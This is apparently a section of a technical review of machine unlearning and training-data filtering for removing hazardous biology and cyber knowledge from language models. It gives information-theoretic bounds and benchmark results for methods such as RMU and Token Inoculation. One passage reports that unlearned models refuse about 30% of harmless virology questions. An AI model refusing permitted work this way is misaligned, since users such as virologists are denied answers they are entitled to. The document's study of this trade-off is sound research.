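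## Lower bounds for removing knowledge from a trained model

The lower bounds for erasing gender rely on every biography having a gender, which varies from one input to the next. Hazardous knowledge, such as how a particular pathogen spreads, is the same for every input. As a label on inputs it therefore has zero entropy, and the formula for perfect erasure gives a minimum loss of zero bits. But the model's weights store this knowledge, and the model uses it on many different inputs, such as exam questions, research papers and requests to troubleshoot an experiment. One therefore has to define what the model should lose before deriving a lower bound.

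### Topics, records and facts

One way to apply the earlier bounds is to label each text by topic, with A = 1 if it concerns virology and 0 otherwise. Feature unlearning, the generalization of rate-distortion theory, then applies too. For a rare topic, perfect erasure needs to remove only a small fraction of a bit from a representation. But an erased representation can keep everything about the text except its topic, so a user who supplies the topic separately can recover the rest, and the weights still contain the answers. The label also groups questions about vaccines with questions about weapons.

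A second option is to define the knowledge by the training records that contain it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to this case. The developer names a forget set, and the result should be nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without those records. The standard is precise, but a retrained model may still have learned a fact from other documents. The standard can also require giving up useful abilities. If a company trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, deleting those records means losing any general mathematical skill that came from them. Yoon and colleagues note that WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, instead tests whether performance in a domain has fallen.

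A third option is a list of facts. This is closer to what a safety team wants, but the list has no natural boundary. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Links between facts also affect which facts survive unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) used the structure of these links to predict, before any unlearning, how models would answer afterwards. Its best predictor had an AUC of 0.834, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A list of facts also leaves out the skill of combining them, which someone planning an experiment needs.

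### The cost in log loss

A list of facts leads to a simple lower bound. Let T be the next token in a benign text, and let K be the knowledge to remove. Let S be everything else the model can use to predict T, including the preceding text and the rest of its knowledge. K needs some entropy, so we treat it as uncertain, as it would be for a reader who hasn't learned it yet and assigns a probability to each of several possible answers.

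A predictor's average log loss, the same penalty as in V-information, equals the conditional entropy of the token plus an amount for wrong probabilities, which is never negative. The best possible average loss is therefore H(T|S,K) with the knowledge and H(T|S) without it. Dropping K raises the best achievable loss by

H(T|S) − H(T|S,K) = I(T;K|S).

The increase is zero if K does not help predict benign text, so forgetting a fact that is useful only for weapons does not reduce capability by this measure.

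It is also zero if S already implies K, but then the model can still work out the fact it was supposed to forget. To prevent this, the developer has to drop some of the knowledge in S too. If J is this extra knowledge and S now stands for what remains, the total cost is

I(T;J,K|S) = I(T;J|S) + I(T;K|S,J).

When J implies K, the second term is zero and all of the capability loss comes from J. The loss can therefore depend more on the facts that imply the hazardous fact than on the hazardous fact itself.

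Suppose removing a fact raises the lowest achievable loss by 1 bit on each token that depends on it, so the best predictor typically gives the true token half its former probability. If one token in 10,000 depends on the fact, the average loss rises by 0.0001 bits. In a related field where one token in 50 depends on it, the average rises by 0.02 bits, or 200 times as much. Both figures can describe the same model, for example if the field makes up 0.5% of the text and contains all the affected tokens. An average over all text can therefore hide a large increase within one field, which is why experiments on unlearning often test related fields separately.

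Removing the same fact could visibly lower an exam score. If one question in 50 depends on the fact and has four equally plausible answers without it, the expected score of a model that otherwise knows everything falls from 100% to 98.5%.

For an ideal predictor, the total extra loss within a single document is at most H(K|S), the uncertainty about K at the start. A fact with 10 bits of uncertainty adds at most 10 bits to the loss on a 5,000-token article, or an average of 0.002 bits per token, because the predictor learns the fact as the article reveals it. The loss can occur again in the next article unless the user puts the fact in the prompt.

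The formula compares ideal predictors, and real unlearning methods can do further damage. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that the capabilities it studied depend mostly on a limited set of network components. Its method, which changes only those components, preserved other abilities substantially better than methods that optimize over the whole network. Localizing the edit can reduce avoidable damage, but it can't reduce I(T;K|S), which depends on the facts and the text, not on where a network stores the facts.

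### The statistical cost of deleting records

Theorems about training records are more developed. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, study a model with d adjustable numbers, trained on n independent records from one population. A user may then ask the developer to delete up to m of them. The main assumptions concern the loss function:

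- It is Lipschitz, so a small change in the model changes the loss by a limited amount.
- It is strongly convex, so it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction and has a single lowest point.
- It is smooth, so its curvature is also limited from above.

The guarantee they require is called (ε, δ)-unlearning. It compares the output after a deletion request with the output of the same procedure on data that never included the deleted records. The probability of any outcome may differ between the two by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The cost is the excess risk, meaning the average loss on the population minus the lowest loss that any model of this kind could achieve. In the worst case, the smallest possible excess risk is of the order of

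1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which exists even without deletions. The second is the extra error that unlearning adds. The upper and lower bounds match up to constants for estimating an average. For general losses, they differ by the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. The lower bound applies even if the developer has kept all the training data.

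Retraining from scratch has a penalty of (m/n)². With a million records, and leaving out constants, the two terms compare as follows:

| Records deleted | Sampling error | Penalty for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The penalty starts to dominate when m exceeds the square root of n.

The error can be this large because the theorem allows the worst possible request. Suppose the model estimates the average of a population in which 1% of values are 1 and the rest are 0. A sample of a million records contains about 10,000 ones. If a request deletes all of them, the retrained model estimates 0 instead of 0.01. The squared error is 0.0001, or (m/n)² for m deletions from n records. The proof of the lower bound similarly constructs populations with different averages that leave identical data after deletion,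 so no unlearning method can give the right answer for all of them.

This example also shows why the penalty is not a lower bound on damage to benign tasks. The error is measured on the whole population, including records like the deleted ones. When the deleted records are hazardous documents, the deletion is meant to make the model worse at predicting such documents. In the example, the retrained model would make no error if it were evaluated only on the zeros.

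The exponential factor barely reduces the penalty under a strict guarantee. With 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, the factor is 0.998. Reducing the penalty to a tenth requires an ε of about 1,150, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of e^1150. The algorithm that Regehr and colleagues propose for such weak guarantees usually returns a model close to the one trained on all the records, so it would be no use for removing a dangerous capability. It still meets the definition because, when nobody has requested a deletion, it occasionally returns a random model from a region that contains every original model the deletion could have started from.

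### Deleting without the original data

A developer may no longer have the training data, or may not want to keep it because someone could steal it. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, study unlearning without "side information", which means that the unlearner receives only the trained model and the records to delete. They ask how many records a user can delete before the excess risk exceeds a threshold α. For convex Lipschitz losses, their answer is of the order of

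m = nεα / √(d · log(1/δ)).

For strongly convex losses, √α replaces α. Ignoring constants, with a million records, ε = 1, α = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the first formula allows about 220 deletions for a model with 100 parameters and 22 for one with 10,000.

The method that achieves this uses differential privacy, which adds randomness during training so that no small group of records has much influence on the result. The method does nothing when a deletion request arrives, but the added randomness lowers the model's accuracy even if no one ever requests a deletion.

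Averages are a counterexample to Huang and Canonne's statement that no method without side information can do better. Suppose a model stores the average of 1,000 numbers, 0.5, and a request deletes ten numbers that are all 1. The unlearner can compute (500 − 10)/990 ≈ 0.495, the same average that retraining would give. The only other information it needs is the number of records, which the definition fixes, and the method works in any number of dimensions. It also works for the linear loss in their proof, whose best solution is a vector of length 1 pointing along the average. The learner can output the average, and the unlearner can subtract the deleted records and rescale the result. The number of deletions this allows does not shrink as the dimension d grows. Their proof relies on a lower bound for differentially private algorithms, and in their abstract they claim the result only for unlearning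 methods based on differential privacy.

Subtraction works for averages because the model and the deleted records together determine the retrained model. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show that this is not true of many other learners. One example is a learner that outputs the smallest value with a positive label. If the positive values are 3, 5 and 9 in one dataset and 3, 8 and 9 in another, the trained model is 3 for both. Retraining without 3 gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A forget-only unlearner, which sees only the model and the deleted record, receives the same input both times, so it cannot match both results. The paper also proves that for the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, no useful forget-only unlearner can satisfy any fixed finite guarantee across all datasets and deletion requests.

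A learner can avoid the problem by storing more about its training data. For the smallest-positive-value learner, Radić and colleagues construct a distribution of datasets with n records drawn from N possible values. The ordinary model contains log₂(N/n) bits of information about the dataset. To recover the retrained model exactly after any request to delete up to m records, the learner must store at least m · log₂(N/n) bits, provided m is at most half of n. With 1,000 records, 1,024,000 possible values and up to 100 deletions, it must store at least 1,000 bits, compared with 10 for the ordinary model.

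In a second example, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) outputs only zeros on every dataset in the construction, so its ordinary output contains no information about the data. Yet with 800 records, supporting exact deletion of even one record requires at least 158 bits.

These figures measure storage, not loss of ability. A developer who keeps the training data can avoid the storage requirement, and the larger figures apply only if the model has to be ready for many different removal requests. Removing one known set of hazardous documents could require much less storage.

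### From records to capabilities

None of these theorems gives a lower bound on what a large language model loses when a developer removes a hazardous capability. Training a neural network is a nonconvex problem, so the bounds on excess risk do not apply. Regehr and colleagues list nonconvex training as a goal for future work, and Radić and colleagues leave open what their storage bounds imply for contemporary architectures.

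Even a theorem that covered neural networks would use the wrong standard of success, because deleting records may not remove a capability. Suppose 1,000 documents explain a dangerous technique and the developer finds 900 of them. Perfect deletion produces a model trained on the other 100, and those may be enough for it to learn the technique. A model might also infer the technique from ordinary biology papers, which leaves no obvious record to delete. The cost of removing the capability could then be far higher than the cost of deleting the records. It could also be lower, because deleting the hazardous documents may remove harmless knowledge that a developer would rather keep.

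### Bounds that assume entanglement

Other recent theorems address knowledge more directly, but some do not bound lost ability. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats the correct answer to a sensitive question as a random variable and derives limits on how much information about it a model's outputs reveal and its hidden states retain. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proves a bound linking its training objective to memorization.

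Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, do derive a minimum loss of other knowledge, in models that process images and text. Suppose the model's score on the target concept has to fall by γ, and that the score changes by at most k for each unit that the weights move. The weights then have to move by at least γ/k. The model is also close to its best on the retained concepts, so its score on them can initially rise by at most b per unit. Finally, moving the weights by a distance r in any direction lowers the retained score by at least ½μr² relative to this initial slope. If γ/k is large enough for that penalty to outweigh any initial gain, the loss is at least

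½μ(γ/k)² − b(γ/k).

For example, if γ = 2, k = 4, μ = 0.4 and b = 0, the weights must move by at least 0.5 and the retained score falls by at least 0.05.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which requires every change to the weights to harm retained knowledge, including changes in the unused directions that null-space methods use. But some changes to a neural network leave every output the same, such as doubling the weights into certain units and halving the weights out of them. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and the result conditional.

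Their experiments do suggest that knowledge from the original training is harder to remove. Under the same settings, two models forgot invented people and landmarks, which they had learned through fine-tuning, much faster than real ones. Under the theory, the invented ones can also be removed without losing capability relative to the model before fine-tuning, because the developer can go back to that model. But slower forgetting does not by itself show how much other knowledge the model must lose.

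*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny et al., 2026) derives a bound for image generators from the overlap between concepts. The internal activations that lead a model to draw a horse, for example, form a region, and κ is the share of that region that other concepts also occupy. If a request for a horse may succeed with probability at most ε after unlearning, and this probability changes with the activations at a rate of at most L, then unlearning must move the activations of other concepts by at least κ(1 − ε)/L on average.

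This bound is on distance, and as with erased embeddings, a large movement can be harmless. The proof needs an additional assumption to get from shared regions to shared prompts. If donkeys occupy 81% of the horse region but only one in 1,000 non-horse prompts is about donkeys, an edit confined to that region might affect only one in 1,000 of those prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on five concepts in the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. On average, no method both removed the target from more than 90% of images whose prompts named it and preserved more than 80% of the model's ability to draw related concepts. STEREO, one of the most thorough methods, preserved 32% of this ability when removing castles (estimated overlap 0.27) but only 2% when removing dogs (estimated overlap 0.89). The researchers did not test harmful concepts.

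### Forgetting a distribution

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, avoid having to list facts or records by treating a whole domain as a probability distribution. They call the unwanted distribution p₁ and the one to preserve p₂, and look for an edited distribution p that is far from p₁ but close to p₂. They measure distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra log loss from predicting data with the wrong distribution. If p must be at least α away from p₁, and all three distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance, the smallest possible extra loss on p₂ is

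(√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))²

when α is larger than KL(p₁‖p₂), and zero otherwise.

Suppose p₁ and p₂ have variance 1 and averages that are 2 apart. The divergence between them is 2 nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Using p₂ as the model gives 2 nats of forgetting with no loss on the data to preserve. Reaching 4.5 nats requires moving p one unit further from p₁, which adds 0.5 nats of loss on that data. The loss therefore begins only when the developer wants the model to predict unwanted data worse than a model of the preserved data alone would. If the averages are only 0.2 apart, the loss begins at 0.02 nats of forgetting and reaches 0.32 nats at 0.5 nats of forgetting.

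Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace KL divergence with a statistical test of whether someone can tell two datasets apart. They derive similar trade-offs for Poisson distributions and several other families. As in the original result, the edited distribution has to belong to the same family as the other two.

This restriction can make the cost look much higher than necessary. In the example with averages 2 apart, a developer could start from p₂, divide the probability of every value beyond the average of p₁ by about 155, and rescale the total to 1. That range contains half of the unwanted data but only 2.3% of the data to preserve. The resulting distribution also gives 4.5 nats of forgetting, at a cost of 0.09 nats instead of 0.5.

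## Measured costs of unlearning hazardous knowledge after training

No theorem gives the smallest loss of general ability that removing hazardous knowledge from a large language model must cause, so researchers estimate the loss by experiment. They test a trained model on hazardous subjects and on general ability, apply an unlearning method, and repeat both tests. The drop in the general score is called the alignment tax. The method succeeds if the hazardous score falls to about the level of guessing while the general score hardly changes.

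The usual general test is MMLU, which has 14,042 four-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model that guesses at random scores about 25%, so only the points above 25 measure knowledge. A model that falls from 58% to 57% has lost one of its 33 points above chance, or about 3% of them.

### WMDP and RMU

Many later studies take their hazardous questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024). The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 expert-written, four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions avoid the most sensitive material and cover knowledge that leads up to it, borders on it or forms part of it. To fail this test, a model must therefore forget some knowledge that is close to ordinary science.

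The same paper introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which makes a model's internal activations useless when it reads hazardous text. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the model, such as the seventh in Zephyr-7B, and a random direction u.
2. Run a hazardous passage through the model and penalize the squared distance between the layer's activations and c·u, where c sets the length of the target.
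3. Run a Wikipedia passage through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and penalize the squared distance between the two sets of activations.
4. Multiply the second penalty by a weight α, add the first, and adjust the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the total. Repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

An earlier version of the method steered activations from an "expert" direction toward a "novice" one. Li et al. then found that this worked because it increased the activations' norm, so a random direction worked just as well.

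They removed biological and cybersecurity knowledge together from three open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | All of MMLU | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65 → 45 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84 → 46 |
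| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80 → 58 |

RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly. An older method, LLMU, lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 13.4 points but its WMDP biology score by only 4.2, so nearly all of the MMLU loss came from the method itself rather than from removing hazardous knowledge.

Scores fell much more in the two subjects closest to the removed material. Zephyr and Yi lost all or nearly all of their above-chance score in introductory virology, and all three models lost between 40% and 64% of theirs in computer security. Scores in college biology, which is less closely related to the removed material, fell by no more than 5 points for any model.

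The overall MMLU score barely reflects this damage, as one would expect from the log-loss account of removed facts. Only 166 of the questions are about virology, so Zephyr's 26.5-point drop on them lowers the overall score by 0.3 points.

Some of the damage may come from the choice of text to protect. Li et al. had collected benign biology papers and programming text for step 3, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia, which differs more from the hazardous text. They suggest that the closer material would have retaught the model the unlearned knowledge. As a result, the training did nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of virology. Li et al. did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

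They also removed three harmless subjects from Zephyr, which separates the problem of precision from anything special about weapons:

| Removed subject | Score on it | Related subject to keep | Score on it | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |

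Removing law cut the above-chance score in jurisprudence by about three quarters, while removing economics cut the score in econometrics by about a fifth. The overall MMLU score can also overstate the cost, because it includes the questions that the model was supposed to forget. More than 1,000 of its questions are about law, so at least 2 of the 4.1 points lost in the law row were intended.

### Questions close to the removed topic

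In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested safe knowledge that is close to the hazardous material, which MMLU barely covers. They sorted the hazardous WMDP questions into 25 categories for biology and 25 for cybersecurity, then had GPT-5.2 write four safe questions for each category. These "boundary" questions resemble the originals in technical depth and style but cover topics such as mechanisms, evolutionary history and diagnosis. The table shows the results after five methods had removed hazardous biology.

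| Method | Zephyr-7B, MMLU | Zephyr-7B, boundary | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 98% | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 57.6% | 47% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 52.8% | 28% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 42.3% | 26% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 47.4% | 67% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 52.7% | 36% | 53.8% | 38% |

With RMU, Zephyr lost about 1 point on MMLU and 51 points on the boundary questions. MMLU's high school and college biology questions would not have revealed the larger loss either, since the score on them fell only from 72.0% to 69.2%. In cybersecurity, ELM lowered Llama's MMLU score by 6 points and its boundary score by 59.

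RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 1 point and Llama's by 20 in these tests, so no single figure describes how much capability it removes. For Zephyr, Diamant and colleagues used the model that Li et al. had released, but for Llama they had to search for good settings themselves. Some of the difference could therefore come from tuning.

The boundary scores may be weak evidence of which facts the unlearned models lost. With 100 questions per subject, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which is small next to these drops. But the original models got 98% to 100% on questions meant for experts and only about 60% on MMLU, so the right answers may be easy to pick out from the wording. In that case, the drops would mainly show that the unlearned models do badly on any text of this kind. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology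 ones.

*RippleBench* (2025) found milder effects when it tested unlearned Llama 3 models on questions at increasing distances from the hazardous biology in WMDP. For nearly all methods, accuracy was lowest near the removed topic and recovered with distance. But even on the nearest questions, which covered the same topics in different words, accuracy fell much less than on the WMDP questions.

Wording could account for part of the disagreement, because Diamant and colleagues asked for questions in the style of WMDP. If unlearned models respond to a question's style as well as its subject, a biologist who asks in plain language will notice less damage than one who phrases it like an exam question. Neither study tested this directly.

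Context can also trigger the damage. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes models that answer a harmless question correctly on its own but become unreliable when the prompt also mentions something from the removed field. MMLU would miss this because its questions come without such context. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) trains a model by reinforcement learning to find questions that expose lost knowledge, instead of using a fixed test.

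### Damage and distance

Damage is also greater closer to the removed material when that material is harmless. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 small sets of passages, and used three methods to remove each set from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average perplexity always rose most on the forgotten passages, less on other passages about the same topic, and least on the other nine topics.

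For Llama and gradient ascent, which simply trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, the researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Passages | Perplexity, relative to the original model | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

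Perplexity and question accuracy rank the methods in the same order but differ on how much damage they did. A perplexity of 2.31 times the original corresponds to 1.2 extra bits of log loss per token, a very large increase for text about unrelated topics, yet the model answered only about 3% fewer of the questions correctly. Forgetting 50 passages about one topic should barely raise an ideal predictor's loss on other topics, so nearly all of this increase came from the method, gradient ascent, which has no term that protects other text. The two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forgotten passages themselves by only 5% to 65%.

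Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before any unlearning. They trained simple regression models on features of the texts, such as how similar the passages to forget were to those to keep. For Llama with gradient ascent, the best model explained 82% of the variation in relative damage for topics left out of its training data, and 71% on a further held-out topic. A developer could use these forecasts to compare versions of a forget set, though the regression model would need new training data for a different unlearning method.

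*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found that the examples closest to the forget set in the model's representations changed most after unlearning, so it trains more often on those examples to preserve them. Unlike protecting only Wikipedia text, this risks the relearning that Li et al. wanted to avoid.

### Paired benign and hazardous requests

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tries to protect the neighboring knowledge directly. The method uses 2,076 pairs of hazardous and benign requests, with both requests in a pair from the same field. It records the model's activations on the benign requests and finds the directions that contain 95% of the activations' variance. Training then raises the model's loss on cybersecurity text, but a projection blocks any weight change that would act on those directions. This is the null-space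 idea from safety training, with the protected space built from the closest benign requests instead of general data.

The protected directions took up about 8% of the dimensions in the layers Ronchetti edited, so most of the dimensions were still available for other changes. The table shows the results for four small models.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Hazardous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
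| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 30.6% → 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 22.5% → 3.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 78.0% → 66.9% |

Qwen began to refuse most hazardous requests but kept nearly all of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Granite lost that knowledge but still answered two thirds of the requests. In the three models whose MMLU scores fell only slightly, unlearning had removed little hazardous knowledge, so those scores do not show how much capability is lost when the knowledge is removed.

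Granite's result looks more like general damage than selective forgetting. It lost 77% of its above-chance score on the hazardous test and 73% on MMLU. When Ronchetti protected 99% of the variance instead of 95%, the losses shrank to 38% and 33%, but they were still close to each other. Ronchetti reports that across the experiments, MMLU fell whenever the hazardous score fell substantially. One likely reason is that the projection protects activations on benign security requests, while most MMLU subjects are unrelated to security and may rely on the directions left open to change.

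The test of benign ability did not detect any of this. All four models, including Granite, passed at least 99.6% of the benign requests after this training, because a model passes by agreeing to answer, even if its answer is nonsense.

### Tracing the whole trade-off

Comparing two unlearning methods at one setting each is often unfair, because one may have removed more knowledge than the other. A better experiment is to run each method at many settings and plot forgetting against retained ability. The best points for each method form a curve, and a method is clearly better than another if its curve is higher throughout.

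Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, measured the cost of unlearning in three models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Researchers train a model on the answers and then try to remove what it learned. With six existing methods, the models' general ability began to fall before their answers had changed much.

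Their own method had a much better curve. It has the model answer each unwanted question several times, selects an answer that scores well on a measure such as difference from the original answer, and trains the model on it. Repeating this makes the original answer disappear, while ordinary training on other questions preserves the model's other behavior. Because the model learns from answers it already tends to give, its behavior changes less than when training pushes it away from a fixed answer.

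For invented authors, the curve measures only the quality of the methods, because a developer could remove the knowledge without loss by reverting to the model from before the TOFU training. No such earlier model exists for hazardous biology, which also shares facts with the biology that users need. The gap that Scholten and colleagues found between the curves still shows that common methods can be far from the best possible even when the knowledge is easy to separate.

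*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) plots similar curves for hazardous biology in Qwen2.5-14B. It measures retained ability separately on virology, general biology and non-scientific subjects. With the existing methods, settings that lowered the hazardous score further generally lowered the virology score too.

Lee and colleagues' figures for RMU again depend on which test measures retained ability. At its best setting, RMU lowered the score on WMDP biology from 79.2% to 22.9% and preserved 91% of the model's average score over the three areas. That average weights each area by its number of questions, so virology hardly affects it. They also report a combined score that uses virology alone to measure retained ability, which implies that RMU preserved only about two thirds of virology accuracy.

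RMU's trade-off can be improved. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU with slightly higher MMLU scores, on both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B.

### Repeated removals

Losses could accumulate if a developer removes one topic after another. Zephyr's loss of 1 point on MMLU was 3% of its score above chance. If each later removal also reduced the remaining above-chance score by 3%, 20 removals would leave 54% of it (0.97²⁰), and the MMLU score would fall from 58% to about 43%. To keep 90% of the above-chance score after 20 removals, each removal could reduce it by at most about 0.5%.

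This is a calculation rather than a measurement, and real losses could be smaller or larger. Different removals may damage the same abilities, leaving less for later removals to damage. Removing several topics at once may also do less damage, as when Li et al. removed biology and cybersecurity together for a total loss of 1 point. But if earlier edits make a model more fragile, later ones could cause losses of more than 3%. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) lists requests that arrive one after another among the practical problems that still limit unlearning.

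Losses can also add up within a single removal. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, limit how much each training step may raise the loss on retained data. They allow a small rise because a limit of zero would stop the unlearning when forgetting and retaining require exactly opposite updates. They prove that the total rise is at most on the order of the sum of these limits, so a thousand steps that may each add 0.001 could add about 1 in total. A developer who limits how much ability a model may lose in total has to divide that limit among all the steps and removals.

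### Restricting knowledge instead of removing it

As Ren and colleagues discuss, knowledge that a model seems to have lost can often be recovered, so the measured loss of capability may come from suppressing knowledge rather than removing it.

Lee and colleagues' method, Token Inoculation, deliberately keeps hazardous knowledge in the model and restricts its use, whereas data filtering tries to keep the model from learning it. They continue a model's training on biology text in which a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence. They then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company that runs the model leaves the marker out, so the model refuses users' hazardous questions.

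The reasoning is that a model can refuse more precisely if it has learned what the dangerous answer is. Qwen2.5-14B refused 97 of the 166 virology questions in MMLU after ordinary refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation.

The table compares the method with RMU. "Hazard" is accuracy on WMDP biology, and "general" is the same question-weighted average over biology, virology and non-scientific subjects.

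| Model | Original, hazard / general | Token Inoculation, hazard / general | RMU, hazard / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 / 63.9 | 17.4 / 49.8 | 28.0 / 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 / 75.8 | 26.4 / 71.0 | 33.5 / 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2 / 79.7 | 17.9 / 74.2 | 22.9 / 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8 / 71.9 | 30.2 / 56.2 | 37.0 / 51.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8 / 73.2 | 22.1 / 74.1 | 29.7 / 52.0 |

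Hazard scores can fall below 25% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-14B, the main model in the study, Token Inoculation lowered general ability by 5.5 points and preserved about 90% of virology accuracy. On the other models, the change in general ability ranged from a loss of nearly 16 points on Llama to a gain of about 1 point on Phi-4. RMU lowered general ability by 7 to 21 points, much more than the 1 or 2 points that Li et al. measured on their models with the full MMLU.

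Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B without the answer options, so that it had to write its own answers. The share of virology questions it answered correctly fell from 34.3% to 29.5% with Token Inoculation and to 24.7% with RMU. With Token Inoculation, it also refused 30% of these harmless questions. Since the share of correct answers fell by only about 5 points, most of the refusals probably replaced answers that would have been wrong. The accuracy score alone does not reflect how often a virologist would get no answer.

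## Measured costs of leaving knowledge out of training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, and the method can cause much of the ability loss. A developer can avoid that damage by leaving the hazardous material out of the training data. Comparing the resulting model with one trained the same way on all the data shows how much the omitted text contributed to other abilities.

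Comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data is the cleanest comparison available, but it takes a lot of compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The experimenter has to train two such models, and another for every further topic or stricter filter. RMU needs only one finished model and a few hundred batches of text.

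The result also depends on how the experimenter filters. Every filter discards some harmless text by mistake, so a more precise filter could reduce the capability loss. If the experimenter replaces the removed text with other text, the model trains more on other subjects, which can hide part of the loss.

### Token and document filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Models this small know too little about weapons for a test to detect the loss of that knowledge, so they removed medicine instead. Biology was the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep.

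Most filters drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens, in two ways:

- With loss masking, the model still reads medical tokens as context, but training ignores how well it predicts them.
- With removal, a marker for hidden text also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

Medical text was widely scattered across documents. About 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, 37% were more than 10% medical, and the remaining 40% contained some medical tokens but no more than 10%. A document filter must either keep the medical text in that last group or remove a lot of non-medical text with it. The filter in this study flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

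Labeling tokens is harder than labeling documents. Rathi and Radford found 600 medical features in the language model Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can describe. They used these features to label a sample of text, then trained a much smaller classifier to label the rest. The classifier's labels differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens.

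### Effective compute

Rathi and Radford express the loss of medical ability in training compute. They first train unfiltered models of several sizes and fit a curve that relates compute C to loss L, typically of the form

L = αC^(−β).

The slowdown is the compute the filtered model used divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text.

This unit makes small changes in loss easier to interpret. If β is 0.05, for example, a model whose loss is 1% too high performs like one trained with 18% less compute, because 1.01^(−20) is 0.82. The unit works equally well for abilities that a developer wants to keep, where a large slowdown is a drawback instead of a success.

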